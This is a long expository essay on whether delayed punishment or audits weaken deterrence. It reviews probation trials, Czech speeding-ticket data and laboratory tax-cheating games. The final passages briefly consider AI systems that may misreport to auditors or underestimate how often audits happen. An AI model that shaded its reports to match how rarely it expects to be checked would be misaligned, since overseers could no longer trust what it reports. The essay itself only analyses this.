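In Andersen's explanation, the early drop occurs because people with an open case are watched more closely and think they are more likely to get caught. The wait can also be a burden. In Norwegian interviews that Andersen describes, people waiting to go to prison called it a sentence before the sentence. He suggests that the stress of a long wait may do harm that appears only after the case ends, and only among people who would have reoffended anyway.

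Simple discounting does not explain why crime would fall first and rise later. With this pattern, a study with a short follow-up could conclude that delay prevents crime. But other things changed in Denmark during these years, and Andersen calls the results "highly suggestive" and not clean causal estimates. When he adjusted for unemployment or for crime trends in Sweden, the five-year share of reoffenders also changed detectably. Reassuringly, he found no effect for two offences whose cases the reform did not slow down. One of them was fraud against unemployment insurance funds, the offence in the data closest to a false report, so the reform cannot show how delay affects that kind of fraud.

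### Hawaii's HOPE programme

The best-known attempt to punish quickly began in 2004, when Judge Steven Alm changed how probation worked for three dozen people in Honolulu. Probation lets a convicted person stay out of prison on conditions such as avoiding drugs and keeping appointments with a probation officer. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, report that under ordinary probation, officers tested for drugs only at scheduled appointments, typically once a month. After a violation, officers could either encourage the person to do better or ask the court to revoke probation, which might mean months or years in prison.

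Alm's programme, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), started with a warning in open court that every violation would lead to jail. Each probationer had to call a hotline every morning to find out whether they had a drug test that day. In the first two months, they had about six random tests a month. Anyone who failed a test went into custody at once, usually had a hearing within 72 hours, and spent a few days in jail before returning to probation. Repeated violations led to longer stays, and people who kept failing tests had to enter treatment.

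Hawken and Kleiman first compared 940 people on HOPE with 77 on ordinary probation. In the HOPE group, the share of positive drug tests fell from 53 percent in the three months before the programme to 9 percent in the three months after it began. In the comparison group, it rose from 22 to 33 percent. Officers had chosen people for HOPE partly because they had recently failed tests, so some would probably have improved anyway. The programme may also have affected the comparison group. Officers said that some people on ordinary probation began to behave better after seeing HOPE probationers arrested in the shared waiting room. Beccaria similarly argued that onlookers learn from prompt punishment.

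A randomised trial that started in 2007 avoided selection bias. People on HOPE were significantly less likely than those on ordinary probation to have been arrested again after three, six and twelve months. The National Institute of Justice reports that courts sentenced them to an average of 138 days of incarceration during the year, compared with 267 days for the ordinary probationers.

Hawken and Kleiman considered the logic of HOPE intuitive, and quoted the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that parents do not threaten a child with a 50-50 chance of being grounded in nine months. But evidence about children may not apply to courts. Dušek and Traxler report that Pratt and Turanovic (2018), who reviewed the criminological research in *Celerity and Deterrence*, questioned the practical relevance of early psychological experiments on children. Those experiments typically measured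 delays in seconds, far shorter than even HOPE's 72 hours.

### The trial at four new sites

HOPE spread quickly, and by 2015 there were similar programmes in 28 states. The federal government paid for a larger trial in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Researchers randomly assigned 743 people to HOPE and 761 to ordinary probation. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) gives the main results:

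| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| Any probation violation | 89% | 82% |
| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Failed to pay fees and fines | 11% | 18% |

None of the differences in arrests, convictions and revocations was statistically significant. With samples of this size, the true difference in arrests could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 1, so the trial rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one. The number of violations may have been higher only because more frequent testing uncovered more of them.

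Results varied between sites with no clear pattern. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, reports significantly fewer arrests under HOPE in Arkansas and Texas. In Arkansas, however, people on HOPE were more likely to have a new conviction. In Texas they were less likely to have a new drug conviction, and there were no significant differences in Massachusetts or Oregon. An earlier analysis, *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie, Zajac and colleagues, 2016), found a significant reduction only in drug-related arrests at one site. HOPE probationers lost their probation sooner at two sites and later at another. With so many comparisons, some of these differences are probably due to chance. A trial of a similar programme in Delaware found no clear reduction in arrests.

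Supporters of HOPE blamed the way the sites had applied it. In a reply on the website of New York University's Marron Institute, they said that jail stays averaged more than ten days per violation, while Hawaii by then used two days for most violations. Some people had to follow as many as sixty rules. The sites also had to keep to a fixed design, and the evaluation counted people from the first day, before the threat of quick punishment had become credible. The first group to enter did much worse than later ones.

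The complaint about long jail stays is less persuasive because, according to the same reply, quick and certain penalties work about equally well whatever their severity. If so, long stays could make the programme more expensive but would not explain why arrests hardly fell. The objection about credibility is stronger, because HOPE had already been running in Honolulu for three years when the Hawaiian trial began.

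Some sites in the new programmes also did not hold hearings promptly, although CrimeSolutions reports that every site met a 60 percent standard on at least nine of the model's eleven elements, which suggests moderate to high fidelity. Not all sites concentrated on the high- and medium-risk people the model was intended for. About 22 percent of participants were low-risk, and people without drug problems could take part. Hawken and Kleiman's evaluation had covered only drug-involved probationers, whose most common drug was methamphetamine. The threat of quick jail may deter people who are regularly tempted to break a rule more than people who would mostly have kept it anyway.

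HOPE's quick penalties applied mainly to drug use, missed appointments and other breaches of probation rules, while ordinary courts presumably still dealt with new crimes at their usual pace. At the four sites, the behaviour that HOPE punished quickly often improved: people missed fewer visits, paid more of their fees and, in a subsample of 149, were less likely to test positive for drugs after a year. The effect did not clearly extend to crimes outside the programme's reach. Similarly, speeding up checks on one kind of report may not make people more honest in others.

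Even these improvements cannot be credited to speed. HOPE shortened T, but its random tests and automatic penalties also raised p, and it lowered F by replacing the threat of a long prison term with a few days in jail. Both randomised trials compared this whole package with ordinary probation. To measure the effect of speed alone, a trial would need a second group with the same tests and jail stays but hearings several weeks later. Because HOPE made checks both faster and more frequent, it offers little guidance on DCAA's decision to do fewer audits so that it could do them faster.

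### Harsher penalties after a delay

So far F has been fixed in advance, but the people who set a penalty may react to the delay. In a 2023 study described by the Association for Psychological Science, Kundro and colleagues examined the sentences of about 150,000 people in Cook County, Illinois, and disciplinary decisions on about 10,000 New York police officers. Penalties were harsher when more time had passed, even after the researchers allowed for the type of offence and other factors.

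Experiments suggested a reason. Participants read about a shoplifter and recommended an average of 10 months in prison if the police made the arrest within 24 hours, but just over 12 months if it took 30 days. They found the delay unfair, and those who found it more unfair wanted a longer sentence. In another experiment, a vandal was to go to prison either the next day or, because of overcrowding, six months later. Participants proposed an average extra fine of $2,010 if he went the next day and $2,580 if he went six months later.

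These increases more than offset ordinary discounting. At a discount rate of 33 percent a year, a penalty has to grow by 2 percent to offset a 30-day delay and by 15 percent to offset a six-month delay. Participants added more than 20 percent and 28 percent, respectively. If judges did the same and offenders knew it, a late penalty could deter more than a prompt one.

There are good reasons to doubt that this happens in practice. The participants were not judges, and they nearly stopped adding to the fine when they learned that the judge had already taken the delay into account, setting an average of $840 for the long delay and $790 for the short one. Victims, unlike outsiders, appear to favour milder punishment as time passes. Most importantly, few offenders are likely to know that judges may punish old offences more severely.

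Court records are also hard to interpret. Tong (2025), in *Temporal Frictions and Judicial Outcomes*, looked at 9,111 more recent cases from Cook County in which the arrest did not immediately follow the crime. Longer delays again went with harsher sentences, but the association was modest, and Tong does not regard it as proof that delay causes harsher sentences. Violent and sexual crimes tended to have both the longest delays and the heaviest sentences. Such crimes may take longer to solve and carry heavier sentences for reasons unrelated to the delay.

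Some rules prevent officials from increasing a late penalty, and others allow them to reduce it. Danish courts, for example, may reduce a sentence if a case has taken unreasonably long through no fault of the accused. In practice, this mainly applies to cases that last more than two and a half years.

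## What happened when speeding tickets were sent late?

HOPE and the Czech fast track made punishment more certain as well as quicker. In Říčany, a commuter town just outside Prague, Dušek and Traxler found penalties that differed only in when they arrived. Cameras there recorded speeding offences, and a small municipal office sent out the tickets, some within days and others after three months.

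The cameras cover five roads and measure each car's average speed over several hundred metres. They record every car, so Dušek and Traxler could follow the same cars before and after a ticket. Their data include 26 million rides and 56,000 tickets from 2014 to 2018. The town ignores speeds less than 14 km/h above the limit. For speeds 14 to 23 km/h above it, the car's owner has to pay a fine of 900 Czech crowns (about $40), which does not rise for repeat offenders. The main analysis uses each car's first ticket for an offence in this range.

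The ticket states the day, time and place of the offence and gives the owner 15 days from delivery to pay. An owner who misses the deadline may owe up to 5,000 crowns. The cameras have no flash or warning sign, so most drivers probably didn't know a camera had caught them until the ticket came.

### Two sources of delay

The first delays were accidental. In autumn 2014 the cameras were already recording offences, but the town could not send tickets until the national police had approved each camera, which happened at different times. In March 2015 a fifth camera began producing more cases than the office could handle, and the median wait between offence and ticket grew from 5 days to 90. The town hired more staff that summer and cleared the backlog. Dušek and Traxler use 14,251 tickets from this period, which were sent an average of 52 days after the offence. After accounting for differences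 in delay between cameras, they found that late and early tickets were similar in the other characteristics they could observe.

From October 2015 to January 2017 they created delays on purpose. The office's software put each day's offences in random order, and one employee worked through about a third of the most recent ones, sending those tickets within four days. The rest waited and typically went out two to four weeks after the offence. This randomised period produced 11,232 tickets and is the better test of very prompt tickets, while evidence on delays of more than a month comes almost entirely from the backlog.

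### Drivers slowed down whenever the ticket came

Before the ticket, cars in both periods broke the speed limit on about a quarter of their rides. Afterwards, this share fell by 10.8 percentage points (44 percent) in the backlog period and 8.2 points (34 percent) in the randomised period. The drop came immediately and lasted through the 24 weeks the researchers tracked.

Late tickets worked about as well as early ones. Tickets sent after 12 to 16 weeks reduced speeding by 0.5 points more than tickets sent within four weeks in one version of the analysis, and by 0.5 points less in another. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors. Very prompt tickets seemed to work slightly better during the backlog, but few tickets were that prompt, and the advantage did not reappear in the randomised period.

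The results differed from what scholars of crime had predicted. Dušek and Traxler invited 1,906 of them to a survey, and 203 completed it. Respondents saw the results for tickets sent after one to two weeks and predicted the results for faster and slower ones. The table compares their average predictions with the estimates, in percentage points. The estimates for prompt tickets come from the randomised period. Those for late tickets come from the backlog, where the comparison group also includes tickets sent up to four weeks after the offence.

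| Outcome | When the ticket went out | Predicted difference | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in speeding | Within 4 days | 5.6 larger | 0.4 larger |
| Fall in speeding | After 4 to 8 weeks | 3.4 smaller | 0.1 larger |
| On-time payment | Within 4 days | 0.6 higher | 1.0 higher |
| On-time payment | After 4 to 8 weeks | 12.4 lower | 5.3 lower |

The scholars predicted payment well, with a median prediction of a 5-point drop for late tickets. Their predictions for speeding were well outside the margin of error, which allows the effect on speeding to be at most about 1.5 points weaker for late tickets and about 1.6 points stronger for prompt ones.

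The result on speeding has changed since the first analysis. *Experience with Punishment and Specific Deterrence*, a preliminary draft by Dušek and Traxler (2015), reported that speeding fell two to three times as much when the ticket arrived within a month. The draft compared rides in the four weeks before the ticket arrived with rides in the twelve weeks after. When the ticket came promptly, those four weeks apparently included the offence itself, which would exaggerate the later improvement. The 2024 study leaves out the ride that led to the ticket. Before that study, Dušek and Traxler's *Swiftness of Punishment* had found only limited evidence of an effect on speeding. By April 2026 they had released the 2024 study only as a working paper, and their summary for a lecture that June gives the same results.

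### Why lateness made so little difference

Dušek and Traxler explain the result with a model of a driver choosing a speed s. The driver gains u(s) from the ride and expects a fine of c(s), which is the chance of a ticket at that speed multiplied by its cost. With probability q the ticket arrives one period later, and otherwise it takes two periods. Leaving out present bias, which would mark down prompt and late tickets equally because neither is immediate, the ride is worth

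u(s) − c(s) × [q × δ + (1 − q) × δ²],

where δ is the discount factor for one period. A first ticket shows the driver that the cameras lead to fines, so it raises the driver's estimate of c(s). The date on the ticket affects only q, the driver's belief about how soon the next one would come.

Changes in q cannot matter much over these delays. Suppose a late ticket convinces a driver who had expected prompt tickets that all future ones will be late. The bracket then shrinks from δ to δ². If a period is three months and the driver discounts at 30 percent a year, δ is 0.94, and the expected fine counts for about 6 percent less. If the response to a ticket weakened in the same proportion, speeding would fall by 10.1 points instead of 10.8. That 0.7-point difference is about the size of the standard errors, so the study could easily have missed it.

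The finding therefore fits ordinary discounting and is not evidence that people ignore delay. The scholars' prediction is harder to explain by discounting, because drivers would have to discount at hundreds of percent a year or more for an extra month or so of delay to remove a third of a ticket's effect. The scholars must have had another mechanism in mind, perhaps Beccaria's.

Research on the size of the fine also suggests that a loss of 6 percent would have no detectable effect. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) uses the same cameras to compare cars on either side of the speed at which the fine rises from about $40 to $85. On average, the higher fine had no statistically significant extra effect. Most drivers who slowed down went below the limit itself, and did not learn that the town tolerates speeds just below 14 km/h over it. They also slowed down at cameras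 that had not caught them, and two years later there was no sign of a return to speeding. Dušek and Traxler call this coarse updating, meaning that drivers conclude that speeding leads to fines without learning the details of the schedule. People who notice so little about the amount of a fine are unlikely to respond much to a delay of a few weeks.

Beccaria's theory, by contrast, does not depend on a discount rate. Dušek and Traxler restate it in terms of mental accounting, the idea that people sort gains and losses into separate mental accounts. A driver would put a prompt ticket in the same account as the offence and a late one in a different account, and so would learn less from the late one. Dušek and Traxler see no reason why this shouldn't apply to speeding, and treat their result as evidence against the theory.

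That conclusion is a little too strong. Every ticket printed the date, time and place of the offence, so the owner knew what the fine was for even after three months. An auditor's letter that identifies the disallowed invoice is similar. A contractor who stops winning work because an agency no longer trusts its bills gets no such explanation, and might never connect the loss with the padded bill. The Czech result shows that people can learn from a late penalty when they are told what it is for, but not whether they can learn from one that comes without an explanation.

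### Late tickets and unpaid fines

Owners were less likely to pay on time when tickets were sent late. During the backlog, owners met the deadline for 72 percent of tickets sent between five days and four weeks after the offence. The share was 5.3 percentage points lower for tickets sent after four to eight weeks, 6.6 points lower after eight to twelve, and 6.8 points lower after twelve to sixteen. These are relative drops of 7 to 9 percent. Traxler and Dušek (2025) estimate in *Fines, nonpayment, and revenues* that raising a speeding fine by 10 percent lowers on-time payment by 1.2 points. At that rate, sending a ticket four to eight weeks after the offence reduced on-time payment by about as much as raising the fine by more than 40 percent would have.

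The evidence for an advantage from very prompt tickets is weaker. In the randomised period, tickets sent within a day raised on-time payment by 4.2 points, but this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and tickets sent on the third or fourth day showed no clear gain. Only 333 tickets in that period took more than four weeks, too few to confirm or contradict the losses seen during the backlog. Those losses also shrank with time, and after 100 days they were no longer statistically significant in most versions of the analysis, probably because the town pursues owners who haven't paid.

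Dušek and Traxler think owners treat a late ticket as a sign of a badly run office. An owner deciding whether to ignore the deadline has to guess how likely the town is to enforce the fine and add a late fee. The ticket gives little information about this, so its lateness may influence the guess. An owner who waited three months for the ticket may expect the office to be just as slow to collect the money, or to give up trying.

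Payment may also have dropped for other reasons. The town has only one year to collect a fine, so a late ticket leaves it less time. That would make payment fall steadily as the delay grows, but payment dropped after about three weeks and then stayed roughly level. Owners may also remember the trip less well and doubt the charge, or resent being asked to pay within 15 days by an office that took three months. The data do not clearly rule out either of these last two explanations.

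Two other experiments make the first explanation more plausible, although neither varied delay. Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2022), in *Salience and Timely Compliance*, added cover letters to 80,000 speeding notices. Letters that stressed the late penalty raised payment, but letters that stressed only the deadline did not, so owners' beliefs about the cost of not paying seem to matter. Burlig and Sudarshan (2026), in *Paying for power*, studied 30,000 Indian households with large unpaid electricity bills. Legal warnings sent by registered post cut the recipients' debts by 11.4 percent. The same warnings had no effect when delivered by hand by local linesmen, who had a history of ignoring unpaid bills. A year later, households that had received a warning from a linesman still did not respond to one sent by post. People can evidently judge how strong enforcement is from how a threat reaches them,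 and the impression can last.

Late tickets didn't make drivers fear the cameras less, probably because even a late ticket proves that the cameras work. Its lateness raises doubts only about the office that collects the money. A late audit could have the same mixed effect on the engineering firm. Its managers would learn that auditors do find padding, but they might also expect the agency to be slow in recovering the money. They would then expect to pay less of F, even before any discounting.

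### The cost of late correction

A late ticket also prolongs speeding, because drivers do not slow down until the ticket arrives. Dušek and Traxler call this effect mechanical because it does not depend on how drivers interpret the delay. When they counted weeks from the offence instead of from the ticket, speeding fell sooner among drivers with prompt tickets than among the others. From the fourteenth week, when everyone had a ticket, the groups were indistinguishable.

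Cars in the backlog sample passed the cameras about once a week on average. During a 13-week delay, a car would therefore make about 14 rides at the old speeding rate, which adds about one and a half speeding rides compared with a ticket that arrived at once. This rough estimate counts only rides on the monitored roads.

Delay weakens deterrence even when the authority already knows about the offence. In *General and specific information in deterring traffic violations*, Lu, Zhang and Perloff (2016) report an experiment in which police in the Chinese city of Tsingtao sent text messages to car owners. General warnings about cameras and penalties made no difference. Owners who were told how many tickets they already had on file committed 14 percent fewer violations over the next month, but only if the information was new to them.

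For other kinds of report, the harm from a delay depends on how many reports people make before they hear back. At DCAA's old average of 885 days, a firm that bills weekly would send about 126 more invoices before hearing back. Dušek and Traxler note that some drivers may even speed up while a ticket is on its way, because they take its absence as a sign that speeding is safe. An early notice can prevent most of this harm even if the penalty has to come later.

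### Learning from a late penalty and fearing a distant one

The Czech study measures only specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the person who receives it. Before their first ticket, drivers could not know whether the office was three days or three months behind, so the delay could not have influenced the offence that led to the ticket. By contrast, a contractor who knows that audits take two years can take the wait into account before padding a bill. At a discount rate of 30 percent, a two-year delay reduces the present value of a penalty by 41 percent, compared with 6 percent for a three-month delay.

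The conditions in Říčany also favoured late punishment. Drivers who exceeded the tolerated speed were almost certain to get a ticket, whereas DCAA audits few low-risk statements. The camera evidence was as good after three months as on the first day. Drivers usually didn't know that a camera had caught them, so few can have spent the delay worrying about a fine.

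## Can waiting for an audit make people more honest?

Someone who pads a bill, unlike most drivers in Říčany, knows from the start that a penalty may follow, and may worry until the risk of an audit has passed. People discount later penalties, which makes lying more attractive, but if the worry is unpleasant enough, a longer wait makes lying less attractive. Researchers have tested this in laboratory games where people can cheat for real money. In two experiments, people were more honest when they had to wait to hear about an audit. In a third, moderate delays led to more cheating, but the longest delay did not.

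None of these games had a penalty large enough to deter someone who cares only about their average payoff. The expected penalty, p × F, ranged from 30 to 61 percent of the gain from cheating. Participants who stayed honest must have had other reasons, such as caution, conscience or worry.

### Three weeks in Trento

Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments*, ran the simplest version at the University of Trento in Italy. Each of 52 students earned €20 by solving ten crossword puzzles and owed €6 in tax. They put whatever they chose to pay in an envelope marked with a private code and handed it to a second experimenter outside the room. That experimenter rolled a die to decide whether to open the envelope, with a one in six chance of an audit. Students caught underpaying owed the missing tax plus a fine of twice that amount.

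For 25 of the students, the experimenter threw the die on the spot. The other 27 knew that the throw would come three weeks later. Both groups had to return on that later date and left their student books as a deposit, so nobody could easily escape an audit by staying away.

Seven of the 25 students (28 percent) paid their tax in full when the audit draw was immediate, compared with 16 of the 27 (59 percent) whose draw was three weeks away. Those who cheated also cheated less when they had to wait, paying a median of €4, compared with €0 in the immediate group. The samples are so small that the true gap in full payment could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 57 percentage points.

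Discounting over three weeks would have been too weak to notice. Muehlbacher and colleagues think the students wanted to avoid three weeks of dread. They cite experiments from the 1960s in which people facing an electric shock preferred to get it over with. A taxpayer can't bring an audit forward, but can avoid the dread by paying in full.

A little dread would have been enough to produce this result. A student who evaded the full €6 had a one-in-six chance of paying €18, an average cost of €3, so cheating still left an expected profit of €3. For a student who otherwise went by the average payoff, three weeks of worry only had to outweigh that €3. The experiment does not show whether dread would grow enough to offset the gain from a padded bill worth thousands.

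Muehlbacher and colleagues warn, as another explanation, that announcing the exact date may have made the audit more salient than it is in real life, where a taxpayer may hear from an auditor at any time over several years or never. They also note that Italy has a large shadow economy, and that Italians may treat tax more as a gamble than people elsewhere do.

### How dread can outweigh discounting

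The economist George Loewenstein added dread to the theory of choice over time in 1987. In his version, people feel part of a future loss in advance, and this feeling makes them worse off, separately from the loss itself. Economists call such feelings anticipatory utility, and they can also be pleasant, as when someone looks forward to a holiday.

Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, write this as a formula. Suppose a person feels a share a of a loss one period before it arrives, a² two periods before, and so on, and discounts everything by δ per period. A certain penalty F that arrives after one period then costs

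(δ + a) × F,

and one that arrives after three periods costs

(δ³ + a³ + δ × a² + δ² × a) × F.

The first term in each expression is the discounted penalty, which shrinks with delay. The other terms represent the dread felt in each period of waiting, so a longer wait adds more terms. With δ = 0.9 and a = 0.1, moving the penalty from one period away to three lowers the total from 1.00F to 0.82F, so delay weakens deterrence. With δ = 0.99 and a = 0.5, the same change raises the total from 1.49F to 1.83F, so delay strengthens deterrence.

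These expressions apply only when people know the penalty is coming. Before they know, people who have cheated may feel anxious about whether an audit will happen. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended the theory in 2001 to cover this anxiety. Unlike dread of a known penalty, which affects only those whom the auditors have caught, it affects everyone who has cheated.

Take an employee who can gain 10 by padding an expense claim, with an audit probability of 0.1 and a penalty of 50. The expected penalty is 5, which leaves a shortfall of 5. Let w be the cost of waiting in fear, and ignore discounting. If the employer keeps the outcome open, everyone who pads a claim bears w, and padding stops paying when

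p × F + w ≥ g,

which requires a w of 5. If the employer reveals the outcome at once but collects the penalty later, only the one in ten who are caught bear w. The condition becomes

p × (F + w) ≥ g,

and w has to be 50. On this theory, an authority that wants dread to do some of the work should delay the outcome, because delaying only the penalty lets most cheaters relax immediately.

### Twenty-two rounds in Vienna

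The Trento students made a single decision, but most people who report for money do so repeatedly. In *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions*, Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler (2016) had 126 students at the University of Vienna file taxes in 22 rounds. In a normal round, the students received 3,000 units of play money and owed 900 in tax. They knew that the chance of an audit was about 15 percent and that anyone caught would have to pay the evaded tax plus a fine of the same amount. Their earnings depended on one round, drawn at random at the end.

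Some students learned after every round whether they had been audited, while the rest found out only after the last round. A session took about half an hour, so the longest wait was only minutes.

On average, students who had to wait for feedback paid 69 percent of the tax they owed, compared with 51 percent for those who received it immediately. Most of this difference developed during the game, as compliance fell round by round among students with immediate feedback and showed no clear trend among the others.

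Dread does not explain this pattern well, because a student who dreads an unresolved audit should be more honest from the first round. The estimate of the initial gap was imprecise, so dread may also have had some early effect. But the students with immediate feedback also had to wait, since they didn't know until the end whether a round in which they had been fined would count.

Kogler and colleagues favour a different explanation, based on how people treat rare events. People who read a description of a small risk tend to choose as if it were larger than it is, while people who learn about it over many rounds in which usually nothing happens tend to choose as if it were smaller. Both groups of students had received the same information about audits and fines, but those who had to wait had only that description to go on. Afterwards they rated the statement that detection was likely 4.2 on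 average on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.2 in the other group. They were also more inclined to say that severe fines had kept them honest.

Experience can mislead even someone who reasons well. A person who files once a year, with a 10 percent chance of being audited each time, has a 35 percent chance of going ten years without an audit and could easily conclude that audits hardly ever happen. The design of the Vienna game may have encouraged a similar conclusion. To make the groups comparable, Kogler and colleagues placed everyone's audits in rounds 3, 12 and 21. By the end of round 11, students with immediate feedback had seen only one audit, a rate of 9 percent instead of the announced 15, and some may have concluded that audits were rarer than announced.

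### A weaker effect in Costa Rica

Mora-Esquivel, Arzadun and Solís (2022), in *Delayed Feedback, Regulatory Fit and Goal Framing Effects on Tax Compliance*, ran a similar game with 186 students in Costa Rica. They used 21 rounds and the same tax rate, audit probability and fine, but drew the audits at random. Some students also saw messages about the benefits of paying tax or the harm done by evasion.

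Waiting raised the share of tax paid by 6 or 7 percentage points, about a third of the effect in Vienna. The difference was statistically significant in only one of three analyses of the totals, the one that also accounted for the students' personalities. The effect may have been smaller partly because Costa Rican students with immediate feedback already paid about two thirds of their tax, which left less room for improvement.

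The gap again widened with time. In the simpler of two round-by-round analyses, it grew from about 2 points in the first round to 10 in the last. Among students who saw no messages, compliance fell by about 0.4 points per round with immediate feedback and stayed level without it. This supports the explanation based on experience, even though the effect differed in size from the one in Vienna.

In both games, however, the students who waited got no feedback while they still had decisions to make, unlike people who report repeatedly under a fixed delay in real life. If the engineering firm files every year and hears back after two years, it gets a result every year from the third year on. So if honesty declines because people learn how seldom audits happen, the delay would presumably postpone the decline in the firm's honesty by two years but not prevent it.

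### The drop after an audit

Immediate feedback could also reduce honesty because, in many laboratory tax games, people evade more just after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who shelter in fresh craters because they think a second shell is unlikely to land in the same place. Players may likewise think another audit is unlikely so soon, or they may be trying to win back a fine. Players can't react to an audit they don't yet know about, so the effect would lower compliance only under immediate feedback.

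The drop after an audit accounts for little of the difference in Vienna. When Kogler and colleagues left out the two rounds after each audit, the gap shrank only from about 19 points to 16. A drop that lasted longer than two rounds could account for more. It can't have played any part in Trento, because the students there made only one decision.

The effect may also arise largely from the laboratory setting. Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, asked players how likely they thought an audit was, and paid them for accuracy. When audits were random and players knew the true probability, their estimates fell after an audit, as the crater explanation suggests. But when audits targeted the players who complied least, audited players concluded that others were more honest than they had thought, and paid more tax.

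Part of the drop also comes from how compliance is measured. Players who already pay in full can't pay more after an audit, so any change in their compliance lowers the average. In the game with random audits, correcting for such limits turned the estimated drop into a rise.

Most of the studies from outside the laboratory that Kasper and Rablen review find that taxpayers comply more after an audit, or about as much as before. The type of audit seems to matter. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found that face-to-face audits generally greatly improved later tax reporting, while audits by post sometimes reduced compliance.

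This weakens the Vienna result as an argument for delay. In the game, students who heard about audits became less honest, so keeping the results from them helped. If an audit usually makes real taxpayers more honest, as a ticket did for Czech drivers, a delay puts off the improvement.

### When only the penalty is late

In Trento and Vienna, the outcome and the penalty were delayed together. Buckenmaier and colleagues separated the two delays in an experiment with 296 people at Harvard University. Participants played 28 rounds of a game in which they guessed which of 32 cards the computer had drawn. A correct guess earned 10 points and a wrong one earned 4, so an honest guess was worth about 4.2 points on average. In four rounds, players could cheat by looking at the card first, which guaranteed 10 points. Cheating also reduced a possible donation to Doctors Without Borders, so that it would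 feel wrong as well as risky.

Players had a 25 percent chance of being caught each time they cheated. The penalty was a fine of 10 points and a one-round suspension, during which the player had to wait for 60 seconds. Counting the earnings lost through suspension, cheating was worth about 6.5 points on average. The table shows how Buckenmaier and colleagues varied the timing, counted from the round in which a player cheated, and how often players cheated when they could.

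| What was late | Player learns the outcome | Penalty falls | Chances used to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | In the same round | 1 round later | 38% |
| Only the penalty | In the same round | 3 rounds later | 53% |
| The outcome, with the penalty straight after | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later | 50% |
| The outcome, with a further wait for the penalty | 2 rounds later | 5 rounds later | 38% |

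Neither discounting nor dread can explain all four results. Discounting predicts the most cheating in the last group, whose penalty came latest, but that group cheated as little as the one with no delay. It also can't explain why the second group cheated so much more than the first, because a two-round delay should matter little at any plausible discount rate.

None of the delayed groups was more honest than the group with no delay, whereas strong dread would have made all of them more honest. The third group is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. These players waited two rounds to learn whether the investigation would catch them, the kind of wait that supposedly made the Trento students honest, yet they cheated 12 points more than players who found out immediately. That difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but there is no sign that the uncertainty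 restrained them.

The experiment also tests the explanation based on experience. Every player learned the result of one decision to cheat before getting the next chance, so all four groups had equally up-to-date knowledge of how often cheating was detected. With that knowledge equal, delaying the outcome no longer made people more honest by itself. We would expect this if the Vienna effect came from a lack of experience.

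Cheating in the four groups seems to depend on when the penalty came. It was 38 percent when the penalty came after one round, 50 to 53 percent after three and 38 percent after five. Buckenmaier and colleagues mention a theory by Manel Baucells and Silvia Bellezza that could explain this pattern. It holds that people gradually adjust to an expected loss, so a penalty may hurt least after a moderate delay. They did not design the experiment to test this theory.

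Buckenmaier and colleagues recommend that punishment be either swift or delayed and combined with uncertainty. Their design can't show that the uncertainty matters, because no group learned the outcome immediately and then waited five rounds for the penalty. The low rate of cheating in the last group could be due to the longer wait alone, which they think is the more likely reason.

The pattern may not be reliable. Four groups give six pairs to compare, so a 15-point difference in at least one pair is more likely to arise by chance than if there were only one pair. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, the effects were statistically significant only among women. Players also received all their money at the end of the session, so delaying a fine changed only when it appeared on the screen. The suspension was the only part of the penalty that players experienced at different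 times.

When to announce an audit draw and how fast to collect the penalty are separate decisions for an authority. Cheating was most common when players learned the result of the draw at once and the penalty came later. An agency that speeds up its audits but still takes years to recover the money may therefore deter less cheating than it hopes. This fits the idea that dread discourages cheating, since a prompt result relieves most cheaters of it. But the evidence for keeping people in suspense is weaker, and suspense also delays correction, which the laboratory games don't account for.

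### Why the laboratory may flatter delay

The games removed most of the ways in which a long delay weakens a threat. No evidence could disappear, and the experimenters controlled the payments or held a deposit, so S(T) was equal or close to one. The participants also knew the audit probability from reliable instructions, so a late result did not make the auditors look disorganised, as late tickets may have done for the office in Říčany. None of the experiments can show how well dread would keep people honest over a two-year delay, when the worry may have faded and the padded bill may be one of many.

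Longer waits can also come with stronger enforcement. If the law lets auditors go back further, people wait longer before an old return is safe, but each return is also more likely to be inspected. Pavel, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *Statute of Limitations for Tax Evasion*, ran a laboratory game in which audits could reach back zero, one, three or six rounds. Compliance rose with the number of rounds, as their model predicted. In the model, this happens because inspection is more likely, so the result is not evidence that waiting itself makes people honest.

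Delay may also make people less willing to comply. The Vienna students who had to wait rated the tax authority's fairness at 4.7 out of 9, compared with 6.4 among those who got immediate feedback. They were also somewhat more willing to say that cheating on tax can be justified in real life. Kogler and colleagues suggest that long uncertainty could make people more honest at first and less honest later. They couldn't test this, because the game ended as soon as the students who had waited learned their results.

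### Firms and software

A company cannot feel dread, though its employees can. An accountant who signs a padded statement may dread the audit for two years, but only if the accountant expects to suffer personally from it. Someone who plans to change jobs, or whose employer will pay the fine, has much less to dread. Fines may also cause less dread than punishments such as prison, since Jaynes and Wilson's respondents were less eager to get fines over with. Spreading the decision among several employees may weaken the dread further.

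There is no basis for assuming that waiting makes a software system worse off. If a program chooses its reports by their expected reward, w is zero unless its designer attaches a penalty to the wait itself. A language model can write that it is anxious about an audit, but that would not show that the wait changes what it reports. Testing this would require varying the delay and comparing the reports.

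The difference between description and experience may apply more widely, because it doesn't require fear. Any person or program that estimates the audit probability from its own record can underestimate it after happening to face few audits. An auditor could limit this by publishing how many reports it checks across all reporters, so nobody has to rely on their own short history.

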